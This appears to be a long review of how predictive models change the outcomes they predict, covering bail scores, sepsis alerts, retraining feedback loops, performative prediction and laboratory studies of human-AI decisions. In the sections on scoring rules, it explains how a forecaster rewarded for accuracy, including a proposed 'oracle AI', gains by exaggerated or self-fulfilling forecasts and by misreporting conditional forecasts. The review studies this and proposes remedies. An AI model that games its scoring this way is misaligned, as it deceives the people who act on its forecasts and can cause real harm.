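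A larger trial of the same score in Utah, with 9,855 cases, allowed a fuller analysis. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lets the value of a decision depend on what the defendant would do with and without cash bail. Cash bail prevents some crimes, makes no difference to many defendants, and may push others into crime. Utah's judges imposed it more often than the score recommended. Seeing the score made them more lenient, and they released 24% of defendants without cash bail when they saw it and 18% when they didn't.

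Whether that was an improvement depended on how heavily the researchers weighted the harms of crime, cash bail and unnecessary bail. The more heavily they weighted the harm of cash bail itself, the more often the decisions made with the score were better.

Parts of this analysis assume that the records include everything that influenced both the judges' decisions and the defendants' behaviour, which is a stronger assumption than the Dane County one. It is more believable in Utah than in most courts because judges there made the first decision from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' accounts of the arrests.

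Such modest effects are typical. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Sepsis alerts and the doctors who respond to them

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and many hospitals use models that warn staff when a patient may be developing it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which one widely used model, the Epic Sepsis Model, missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

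The model seems more likely to have done badly in this test because it missed a lot of patients than because its alerts prevented sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention that prevention might help to explain the result, since a patient counts as a false alarm if an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis. But the effect would have to be very large. Suppose 100 patients were going to develop sepsis and the model flagged 60 of them. For the model to seem to miss 67% of cases, treatment would have to prevent sepsis in 40 of those 60, leaving 20 flagged patients among 60 cases.

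Doctors' actions can also make an alert look better than it is. A doctor who suspects an infection may order blood cultures or start antibiotics. If the model uses those orders or their results, its risk score will rise because the doctor is already worried, and the alert may be correct without giving the doctor any new information.

A fairer test counts only the predictions the model made before clinicians acted. Suppose that, out of 100 patients with sepsis, a model flags 80 before the formal diagnosis, but 50 of those alerts come after a doctor has ordered blood cultures. Its sensitivity is 80% if the hospital counts every alert and 30% if it counts only the earlier ones. The hospital wants to know how many patients the model could bring to a doctor's attention sooner, and the lower figure is closer to that.

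This test works best while the model's alerts are hidden from doctors. Once alerts are live, some doctors will order cultures because of them, and the hospital has to work out whether the alert or the order came first. The test can also underrate a good model, because doctors act quickly on obvious cases and leave the model little time to flag them first.

Early alerts still help only if they lead to better treatment. Liu and colleagues cite one warning system that led to more treatment, and before-and-after comparisons suggesting that another reduced deaths. These findings are more encouraging than a high AUC because they concern what happened to patients. But a hospital that installs a new alert may also retrain its staff or change how it treats sepsis, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the alert.

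### Are trials worth the time and money?

The main objection to trials is that they are slow and expensive, and that a result from one court or hospital may not hold in another. Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They expect effects in social settings to be small, so many trials will be too small to detect them. A test of the school's warnings that needs about 1,900 students per group when the school randomises individual students might need 6,600 per group if it randomises counsellors with 50 students each and results vary moderately between counsellors.

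Trials can also mislead about how a system will perform later. Staff may pay more attention to a tool when they know researchers are studying it. A programme may work only while it is small. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot study but not in a larger trial, because its limited staff couldn't help so many patients promptly.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. A court can randomise which scores a judge sees, as Dane County did, without taking any decision away from the judge. An organisation that can't introduce a system everywhere at once can randomise the order in which its offices get it. It can also use silent running to reject poor models before paying for a trial.

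A single trial can also help evaluate systems that weren't part of it. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to test Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, as a substitute for the judge. Like the risk score, it would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. The result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but researchers could run those on the same cases without a new trial.

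A harder objection to answer is that results from one setting may not hold in another. The Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring everywhere, yet showing it to judges hardly changed the release rate in Dane County and raised it by about 5 percentage points in Utah. A court elsewhere can't be sure which result to expect. But measuring the score's accuracy would not have shown how judges in either place would respond, so the difference between them is a reason to run trials in more places rather than to rely on accuracy.

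When a trial isn't feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies. Liu and colleagues suggest combining small randomised studies with larger sets of ordinary records. The records make the estimates more precise, and the randomised cases give some protection against confounding.

The harm a trial may do also has to be weighed against the harm of not knowing whether the system works. Suppose a district with 5,000 students shows counsellors the scores of a randomly chosen half for one year. If the warnings would cut failures from 28% to 24%, hiding the other half's scores leads to about 100 more failures that year, which is a serious harm. But if the warnings do nothing, the district can find out within a year and spend the system's budget on more tutors.

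## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it has influenced?

When a model's predictions stop matching the outcomes, developers usually retrain it on newer data. This works well if something outside the model has changed, such as the exam. But if the predictions were wrong because staff acted on them, the new data come from students who got help because of the old model. The retrained model will then change who gets help next year.

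Suppose a school predicts a single risk of failing maths for a large group of similar students. The higher the prediction, the more tutoring it gives the group, so that:

failure rate = 0.6 − 0.5 × predicted risk

A prediction of zero would bring no tutoring and 60% would fail, so the group's baseline risk is 60%. The school's first model uses records from before it had tutors and predicts exactly that. Each summer, the school retrains the model on the latest year's results alone:

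| Year | Predicted failure | Actual failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41.25% |
| 5 | 41.25% | 39.4% |

The prediction moves towards 40%, and its distance from 40% halves every year. At 40%, the prediction matches the outcome, so retraining changes nothing. More students now fail than in the first year, 40% compared with 30%, because the lower prediction brings less tutoring. The school might still be pleased, because the model's error has fallen from 30 points to zero.

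### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general theory of such cases. In performative prediction, the data distribution depends on the model in use, whereas developers normally assume that it is fixed. D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using a model whose adjustable numbers are θ. The theory covers changes to people's features as well as to their outcomes, so it is broader than outcome performativity.

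There are two ways for a model to be the best one in this setting:

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that follow from using it.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model, when used, would have a lower average error on the data that follow from its own use.

A stable model θ_S minimises E[loss(Z; θ)] over θ, with the data Z always drawn from D(θ_S). An optimal model minimises the same expected loss with Z drawn from D(θ), so the data distribution changes with each model being compared.

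In the tutoring example, 40% is the stable prediction. To find the optimal one, let p be the predicted risk and q the actual failure rate. The expected squared error against each student's yes-or-no outcome is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the error due to chance, which is largest when half the students fail. The second is the error from misstating the rate. Replacing q with 0.6 − 0.5p gives a total error of 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 0.425.

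| Prediction | Actual failure | Error from chance | Error from misstatement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 42.5% (optimal) | 38.75% | 0.23734 | 0.00141 | 0.23875 |
| 60% (baseline risk) | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The most accurate forecast therefore overstates the risk by 3.75 percentage points. The higher forecast leads to a little more tutoring, which moves the failure rate further from 50% and makes individual results easier to predict. A model can reduce its error by fitting current conditions better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing people towards conditions in which prediction is easier, which they call steering.

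A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and seeing whether retraining on those data changes it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using such a model never contradict it. Optimality is much harder to confirm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that using that model would produce.

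### When does retraining settle down?

Economists have long asked whether a published forecast can come true if people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true even after people react to it if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, but they did not show that retraining would find such a forecast.

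Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount γ as the model's numbers change.
- The loss function is smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the data or the model.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If the model's numbers change by some amount, the distribution moves by at most ε times that amount, and ε is less than γ/β.

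Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the tutoring example, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if a one-point change in the prediction changes the failure rate by less than one point. Here it changes the rate by half a point, so the distance halves each year.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to a school, everyone in a group is tutored if their predicted risk of failing is at least 50%, and nobody is tutored otherwise. Tutored students always pass and untutored students always fail. If the model predicts 100%, everyone is tutored and passes, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Everyone then fails, the next model predicts 100%, and the cycle repeats forever. The optimal prediction is 50%, which is just high enough to trigger tutoring.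 Nobody fails, so the forecast is 50 points too high every year. Schools often use thresholds, but few have tutoring this effective.

The theory also assumes that using the same model again would produce the same data. In a real school, last year's tutoring may leave students better prepared this year, or the tutors may have quit.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence on outcomes. However, their upper limit on the gap is loose. In the tutoring example, it allows a gap of 50 percentage points, but the actual gap is 2.5.

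### A prediction that brings about failure

Now suppose a second school gives less help to students it expects to fail, because it regards them as lost causes. Its failure rate is:

failure rate = 0.4 + 0.5 × predicted risk

If the first model predicts a 40% failure rate, 60% of students fail. Repeated retraining moves the prediction to 60%, then 70%, then 75%, and it eventually converges on 80%. At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, but twice as many students fail as would have if the school had predicted no failures.

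The optimal model is worse for students than the stable one. If the model forecasts a failure probability of p for every student, its expected squared error is 0.4 − 0.3p, so the most accurate forecast is that every student will fail. In that case 90% do fail, and the error is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable model.

Neither stability nor optimality, as defined here, takes account of how many students fail. In the first school, a forecast of 100% is the least accurate one possible, but it leads to the fewest failures because it brings so much tutoring that only 10% of students fail.

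A model of baseline risk avoids some of these problems. If the first school correctly estimated baseline risk each summer, it would get 60% every time, keep up the tutoring and have a 30% failure rate. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions, a baseline predictor re-estimated this way doesn't change when retrained, even though it doesn't minimise the error after deployment. To estimate baseline risk, the school needs some students whose help didn't depend on the model, or older records that still describe its students. It can't get the estimate by fitting the latest results.

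### Choosing the decision directly

The first school could reduce failures by exaggerating its predictions, but staff would soon stop believing them. It makes more sense to estimate what would happen under each decision and then choose one.

Kim and Perdomo develop this approach for outcome performativity. They point out that different loss functions can represent conflicting aims. Squared error rewards accurate forecasts even if more students fail, while a loss that counts failures rewards good results regardless of accuracy. Developers normally have to train a separate model for each aim.

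A single model, called a performative omnipredictor, can provably serve many aims. It estimates the chance of the outcome for a given person under each available decision, and a user then picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under her own loss function. For every loss function in a set chosen beforehand, the resulting decisions are almost as good as those of the best rule in some comparison class. The model doesn't have to capture every detail of how decisions affect people. Its size depends on how complicated the loss functions and comparison rules are, and on the number of possible decisions.

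In the invented school with three groups, tutoring lowered the failure rate by 40 points in group A, 10 in group B and 5 in the third group. A school that wants to prevent at least one failure for every five tutoring places would tutor only group A, while a school that accepts one for every twelve would tutor A and B. Both schools can use the same estimates. This is close to Zezulka and Genin's argument for reporting the outcome under each option, but adds a mathematical guarantee.

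The main drawback of Kim and Perdomo's learning method is that it uses data from randomly assigned decisions, and such experiments have ethical and practical limits. The theory also leaves out people who change their features to get a better score. But with random assignment, the method doesn't have to assume that predictions have only mild effects, whereas earlier methods for finding optimal models did.

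### Hospital models after an update

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2021) examines what happens when a hospital or lender replaces a risk score that already guides its interventions. The old score has affected the outcomes, so a new score fitted to them is miscalibrated once the old one is no longer used. With repeated updates, scores may converge to a value that predicts their own effect, or swing between two values, as in the school that alternates between tutoring everyone and tutoring nobody. Better methods of fitting the model can make its performance worse, because they fit the altered outcomes more closely.

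Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the self-fulfilling case using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. In the simulation, when a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who trust it give only palliative care, and the patient dies. The next version of the model is trained on data that include this death.

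At first, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of patients who would have survived. This false-positive rate kept rising over 50 updates, while the area under the ROC curve (AUC) stayed roughly the same. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but it predicted death for more of them. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

In another test, when predictions had no effect on patients, a model built on the first two years of data and never updated did worse than one updated every year, but it did better when they did. Updating on the most recent year alone was one of the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital records. Keeping the original training data slowed the damage, as did doctors sometimes ignoring the model.

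Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and it is far from normal practice. Few doctors would give up on every patient a model flagged, and some of the patients who might have lived would survive even under palliative care.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining a model whose warnings sometimes save patients. When 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With thresholds set to catch 90% of deaths, its specificity fell from 44% to 27%. The patients who were saved had looked very ill, so the retrained model learned to underestimate the risk for patients who look very ill.

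The drop is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths. One reason may be that the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly predicted to survive would instead die of neglect. Survivors usually far outnumber deaths, so even 1% of them can add many deaths among patients who seemed safe, and these are hard for any model to predict.

Vaid and colleagues also found that using one model can make the data worse for training another. In their records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed an acute kidney injury. If a kidney model prevented the injury in half of the cases it correctly flagged, 185 of these deaths would disappear from the records. A new mortality model had a specificity of 54% when trained on the remaining records, compared with 63% when trained on the original ones. Even a model that is new to a hospital can therefore be trained on data that another model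 has altered.

The most reassuring evidence comes from CHARTwatch, which since October 2020 has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about patients likely to deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and surveyed clinicians to estimate how often an alert prevented the deterioration it predicted. They used the results to choose realistic settings for simulated retraining. The setting closest to their findings assumed that about one alert in ten changed the outcome. The AUC fell by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up.

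For a hospital with a similar system, one update probably does little harm, and a long series of them needs checking. But deciding whether an alert kept a patient from deteriorating takes judgement, because nobody knows what would have happened without the alert.

Developers can limit the damage by leaving altered outcomes out of the new training data. Adam and colleagues found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked nearly as well as dropping only the patients whose outcomes it had changed. Colacci and colleagues also suggest dropping patients who had an alert and then stayed well. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, however, similar fixes did not restore the lost specificity.

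Dropping every flagged patient from the retraining data leaves few high-risk patients to learn from. Dropping only the flagged patients who stayed well keeps those who died, so the next model may overestimate the risk for patients like those flagged.

### Retraining on accepted cases

A lender's interest rates can affect who defaults, and the lender learns about repayment only from applicants it accepted. *Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies 24 papers on feedback loops and lists only one, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, under loops that change the outcome.

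Valdrighi and colleagues studied both effects together. They showed that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a model as far from the stable one as the range of possible models allows. This can happen even if the model has no effect on repayment, as in their example of a lender that accepts only the rarer type of applicant. The usual convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome.

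The proposed remedy trains the model against a worst case for each refused applicant. This keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable one over repeated rounds, but doesn't guarantee that it will stop changing. The lender can narrow its ranges for refused applicants using earlier rounds in which it accepted similar people, provided it can assume a limit on how much a new model changes their chance of repaying. If that limit is wrong, the ranges may exclude the true values. Because the target is still the stable model, the method also doesn't protect borrowers if that model drives them into default.

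### When accuracy is the only reward

Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as given, so when it converges, it reaches a stable model. The result can differ if a developer deploys several models and keeps the most accurate one, or pays an expert for accuracy when the expert's forecasts influence events. Both practices reward forecasts that make the outcome more predictable.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A strictly proper rule gives a forecaster her highest expected score only if she reports what she believes. Squared error is one such rule, if a lower error counts as a higher score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

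*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. It defines an honest forecast as one that matches what the forecaster believes will happen once she has made it. In the first school, the only honest forecast is 40%. The paper proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a different forecast scores better. When the relationship between forecast and outcome is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is extreme.

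In the tutoring example, if the school raises its forecast from 40% by a small amount d, the expected error changes by −0.1d + 2d². The reduction in error from more predictable results is proportional to d, while the added error is proportional to d². A small enough exaggeration therefore lowers the expected error, unless the forecast has no influence or the chance of failing is exactly 50%.

They also prove a limit on how far the optimal forecast can be from the actual probability. For squared error and two possible outcomes, the limit is the forecast's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the first school, that is 0.5 × 7.5, or 3.75 percentage points, which is exactly how much the optimal forecast overstates the risk. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

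A forecasting error of a few percentage points can matter when a situation has several honest forecasts. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because the chance of a run would match whichever one was published. Under the example's formula for how readers respond, forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected squared error, and a run would then happen about 95% of the time. A forecast of about 3% would have a slightly higher expected error, but the chance of a run would be only 8%.

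Oesterheld and colleagues wrote with "oracle AI" in mind, a proposed kind of system that would make forecasts but not pursue goals of its own. Some researchers think such a system would be safer than one that acts. The bank example is a reason to doubt this, since a forecast alone can do harm.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is a better scoring rule. For yes-or-no outcomes, if the forecast's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build rules under which the best forecast is as close to honest as the designer likes. Their bound implies that such a rule has to penalize misstatement heavily relative to how much it rewards certainty. They also prove that no rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes, so this remedy would not help with a forecast of a student's grade. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs another class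 of rules that discourages manipulation, in a model that includes audits, which someone would have to carry out.

Another approach is to train the predictor as if its forecasts had no influence on outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining, some other learning methods and prediction markets lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. But an honest forecast can still be a bad one to act on, as in the second school, where the honest forecast is that 80% of students will fail, and 80% do.

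A third possibility is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as a student's chance of failing with a tutor and without one. If the forecast affects her result only by influencing whether she gets a tutor, these two chances stay the same whatever the predictor reports. But the school can check only the forecast for the option it chose. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of failing without a tutor and a 50% chance with one. A predictor that reports 90% for both will probably lead the school not to give her a tutor. Its expected squared error is then 0.09, compared with 0.25 if it had reported the true chances and she had got the tutor. To remove this incentive to misreport, the school would sometimes have to decide at random whether a student gets a tutor.

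The school could also evaluate the predictor only on a hold-out set of students whose forecasts nobody saw, though those students may miss out on help. A forecast that nobody sees can't make a student's result more predictable, so exaggerating it would no longer improve the predictor's measured accuracy.

### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. High-risk uses include credit scoring and several uses in education.

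The article's wording fits a hospital model that updates itself on outcomes it has altered, but it is less clear whether the wording covers a model that a developer retrains by hand once a year. The article doesn't specify a training target, so a developer still has to decide whether to predict recorded outcomes, baseline risk or the outcome under each decision.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this requirement would apply to most high-risk uses, including credit and education, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it for those uses, to December 2027 at the latest. Developers should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

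## Do laboratory results on perceptual tasks carry over to real decisions?

The benefit of a prediction depends on how people respond to it, and much of the evidence about their responses comes from laboratory and online experiments. In a typical experiment, participants look at a case, see an algorithm's suggestion and give an answer, which the researchers compare with a known correct answer. The participants' answers can't change the correct one, whereas a school counsellor who acts on a warning about a student may change whether that student fails.

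### Counting jellybeans

The number of jellybeans in a picture is a simple example of a fixed answer. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) asked people to estimate such numbers with an algorithm's help and made some of them wait for its suggestion. The delay helped people judge how accurate the algorithm was.

The number of beans does not depend on anyone's guess. Participants can also see nearly everything that matters, and there is little room to disagree about what the label means, because it is a count. Guerdan and colleagues therefore expect the result to carry over best to real tasks that share these features. Checking a satellite map of present forest cover is a good candidate. Reading mammograms matches less closely, because hospitals never learn about some of the tumours they miss.

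Park and colleagues have more serious decisions in mind, such as whether to consider someone for parole. A delay might well make a parole board think harder about a risk score. But parole changes what a prisoner can do next, so an experiment with jellybeans can't show whether thinking harder would lead to better parole decisions.

A delay may not even have the same effect for all fixed answers. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found in seven studies with 1,928 people, reported in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, that people judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. Both findings could be right, because if waiting makes people more suspicious of an algorithm, it will improve their judgement of a bad algorithm and worsen their judgement of a good one.

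### What 72 experiments left out

Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies to see how often experiments deal with the complications of real decisions. They started from *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments published mainly at leading conferences from 2018 to 2021. They added papers from the same conferences in 2022 and some recent preprints, kept only studies in which a prediction informs a decision, and left out those focused on language processing.

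Of the 72 studies, 66 made the same three simplifying assumptions:

- The recorded label is the thing people care about.
- The person and the model have the same information.
- Decisions have no effect on outcomes.

The other six each looked at one complication. Two, for example, gave participants facts about a house that were missing from the price model. None of the 72 varied the effect of an intervention or studied several complications together.

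Lai and colleagues list experiments on re-arrest, loan default and school dropout, all of which real decisions can change, so the 66 studies did not all use tasks like counting jellybeans. Guerdan and colleagues class an experiment on re-arrest and loans as decision-dependent because the decisions of real judges and lenders had shaped its data. But its participants were reading about old cases and could not jail anyone or refuse anyone a loan. The researchers marked their answers against what had happened after somebody else's decision.

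To judge whether an experiment applies to a real setting, Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking whether both involve the same kind of outcome. This check gives a good reason not to rely on experiments about estimating jellybeans when planning a tutoring programme. However, experiments with old court records pass the check when they should not, because they concern a decision-dependent outcome but treat it as a fixed answer.

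Part of the explanation is convenience. Lai and colleagues observe that researchers tend to choose tasks for which a dataset already exists, and re-arrest has popular public datasets. They also propose describing a task by how much is at stake, how much expertise it needs, how subjective it is, and whether the AI imitates human judgement or finds patterns that people miss. None of the four captures decision dependence. Spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting re-arrest are both pattern-finding tasks, but the decision can change the outcome only for re-arrest, which a judge can prevent.

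### Judging tutors' praise

An experiment about education can have a fixed answer too. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 216 messages that tutors had written to praise a student in a simulated maths lesson. Two senior tutors labelled each message as effective praise or not, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. Then 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged some of the messages with and without help from GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

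The experts had labelled the messages before any participant saw them, so the outcome was decision-independent. If the question had been whether the praise made a student try harder, or whether more training would improve the tutor's next message, the outcome would have depended on somebody's decision.

The researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4's labels were right 80% of the time. Participants did worse than that, with or without its help:

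| | Trained tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct when shown GPT-4's label | 70% | 74% |
| Wrong when the label was wrong | 66% | 76% |
| Wrong when the label was right | 21% | 13% |

In some rounds, participants also saw GPT-4's written reasons. These made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on agreement. Either kind of explanation made people spend several more seconds on each message.

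Chen and colleagues call the third row of the table over-reliance and the fourth under-reliance, but the evidence doesn't fully support either name. Even in the round without AI labels, participants were wrong about half the time on the messages GPT-4 got wrong, so its labels account for only part of the 66% and 76%. The tutors' "under-reliance" consists of disagreements with three experts. Even without AI, the tutors agreed with those experts no more often than the people recruited online did. Perhaps the tutors, whose average age was 22, were not very expert. Or perhaps the experts' labels measured how well a message followed the written guidelines on praise, which anyone could learn from the short training that all participants received.

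### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, read and analyse a newer and almost entirely different set of papers, all on generative AI. Both measure effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

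| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than both partners when the person was the better judge (+0.46) and worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between options or gave a number. Pairs did better in tasks where people created something, such as a piece of writing.

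Neither analysis classifies its studies by whether the decision could change the outcome. The tasks the 2024 paper describes include spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying satellite images and birds, all of which have decision-independent outcomes. It also covers a study of how clinicians choose antidepressants, where the choice of drug can change how the patient fares.

But to be included in the review, a study had to report scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. This rule makes decision-dependent outcomes hard to include. Researchers can easily calculate all three scores when a task has an answer key, but with real patients they would have to know how each patient would have done on a drug she never took. For the same reason, researchers in the Dane County bail trial could give only a range for the results of always following the risk score.

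The 2026 analysis drops the requirement to test the AI alone, so it could include more experiments with real consequences. However, it excludes simple predictive models, such as the risk scores that many schools and courts use, so it can't show whether researchers have filled the gap that Guerdan and colleagues found.

Results also vary widely among tasks whose answers are all fixed, which these averages don't show. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for both hotel reviews and birds. With the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. With the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, more than either scored alone. A result that doesn't carry over from reviews to birds may not carry over to bail decisions either.

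### The case for carrying results over

The argument that laboratory results carry over is that these experiments are mainly about how people use advice. Researchers can study how a prediction changes a decision without studying how the decision changes an outcome. If written reasons make people more likely to agree with a model about praise, they may also make a counsellor more likely to agree with it about a student. This effect does not seem to depend on whether the decision affects the outcome.

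This view has some support, since the two meta-analyses reached the same broad conclusion about different kinds of AI. However, explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons are exploratory, because studies that offered explanations may have differed in other ways.

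Stakes and expertise also limit how far laboratory results carry over to real decisions. A participant who miscounts jellybeans loses little, so Lai and colleagues doubt that low-stakes tasks are a good way to study trust. This would be a problem even if real decisions never changed outcomes.

Decision dependence also makes it harder for people to learn from experience whether to trust an algorithm. One of the experiments that Guerdan and colleagues re-examine found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In a laboratory it is clear what counts as a mistake, but it may not be when the decision affects the outcome. In group A of the invented school, 60% of students fail without a tutor and 20% fail with one. A counsellor who gets tutors for ten of these students because of a model's warnings will see about eight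 of them pass. She may decide that most of the warnings were false alarms and start to ignore them, although the tutoring prevented about four failures. Experiments on trust that tell people the right answer after each case can't reproduce this problem, because their feedback does show whether the advice was good.

### When overriding the score is right

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance on AI as accepting its advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds this definition confused even for questions with fixed answers. Accepting advice that has a 90% chance of being right is reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

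One proposal is to measure how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and to compare that person with an ideally rational one who has the same information. The person's losses then come from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or from following it in the wrong cases. This is an improvement, but the framework still scores each choice against one correct answer per case. Scoring a tutoring decision would require two outcomes, the student's result with a tutor and the student's result without one.

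When decisions affect outcomes, scoring participants against recorded outcomes can reverse an experiment's conclusion. Suppose researchers take the old records of 100 students from group A, of whom 75 had tutors and 30 failed. A model that predicts recorded outcomes gives each student a 30% risk of failing, so the algorithm suggests "will pass" every time. According to the records, a participant who always agrees is right about 70 students, and one who always disagrees is right about 30. But the school wants to know which students would fail without a tutor. If 60 would, always agreeing is right for 40 students and always disagreeing is right for 60.

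Suppose next that adding a written explanation raises the share of suggestions people accept from 50% to 80%, whichever student they are looking at:

| Suggestions accepted | Right about the recorded result | Right about failing without a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| 80% | 62 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

The researchers would report that explanations improve accuracy by 12 points. A school that adopted explanations because of this result would make its counsellors 6 points worse at recognising who needs help. The school could make this mistake even if the behavioural finding, that explanations make people agree with the algorithm more often, carried over perfectly.

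Guerdan and colleagues point to studies of systems used outside the laboratory, including some in child welfare, that found staff who seemed to rely too little on a tool whose prediction target was flawed. As of 2023, no experiment had tested how to tell justified doubts about a model from a general dislike of algorithms. Managers who can't tell the two apart may press experienced staff to follow a bad score.

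This does not show that people who override scores are usually right. A counsellor may ignore a warning out of habit or prejudice, or because she is busy. But an experiment that grades her decisions against past records counts an override as the same error whether her reasons were good or bad.

### A better experiment

A better experiment would vary whether participants' decisions affect the outcome and keep everything else the same. Researchers could invent a class of students and fix each student's result with and without a tutor. Half of the participants would assign a limited number of tutors and see results that depended on their choices. The other half would see the same student profiles and algorithm's scores, but would only name the students they expected to fail. If a delay or an explanation had the same effect in both groups on how often people followed the score, that would support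 applying laboratory findings about behaviour to real decisions.

The researchers should also vary what the model predicts. Some participants would get a model that predicts recorded outcomes and others a model that predicts baseline risk, and everyone would learn which students in the old records had tutors. People with justified doubts would probably override the recorded-outcome model more than the baseline-risk model, mostly for students like those in group A, while people who simply dislike algorithms would probably override both about equally.

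Researchers would score each participant by the number of failures her choices prevented, compared with the number that the best possible use of the same tutors would have prevented. They could also report accuracy against the old records, to show how often the two measures favour different explanations or displays.

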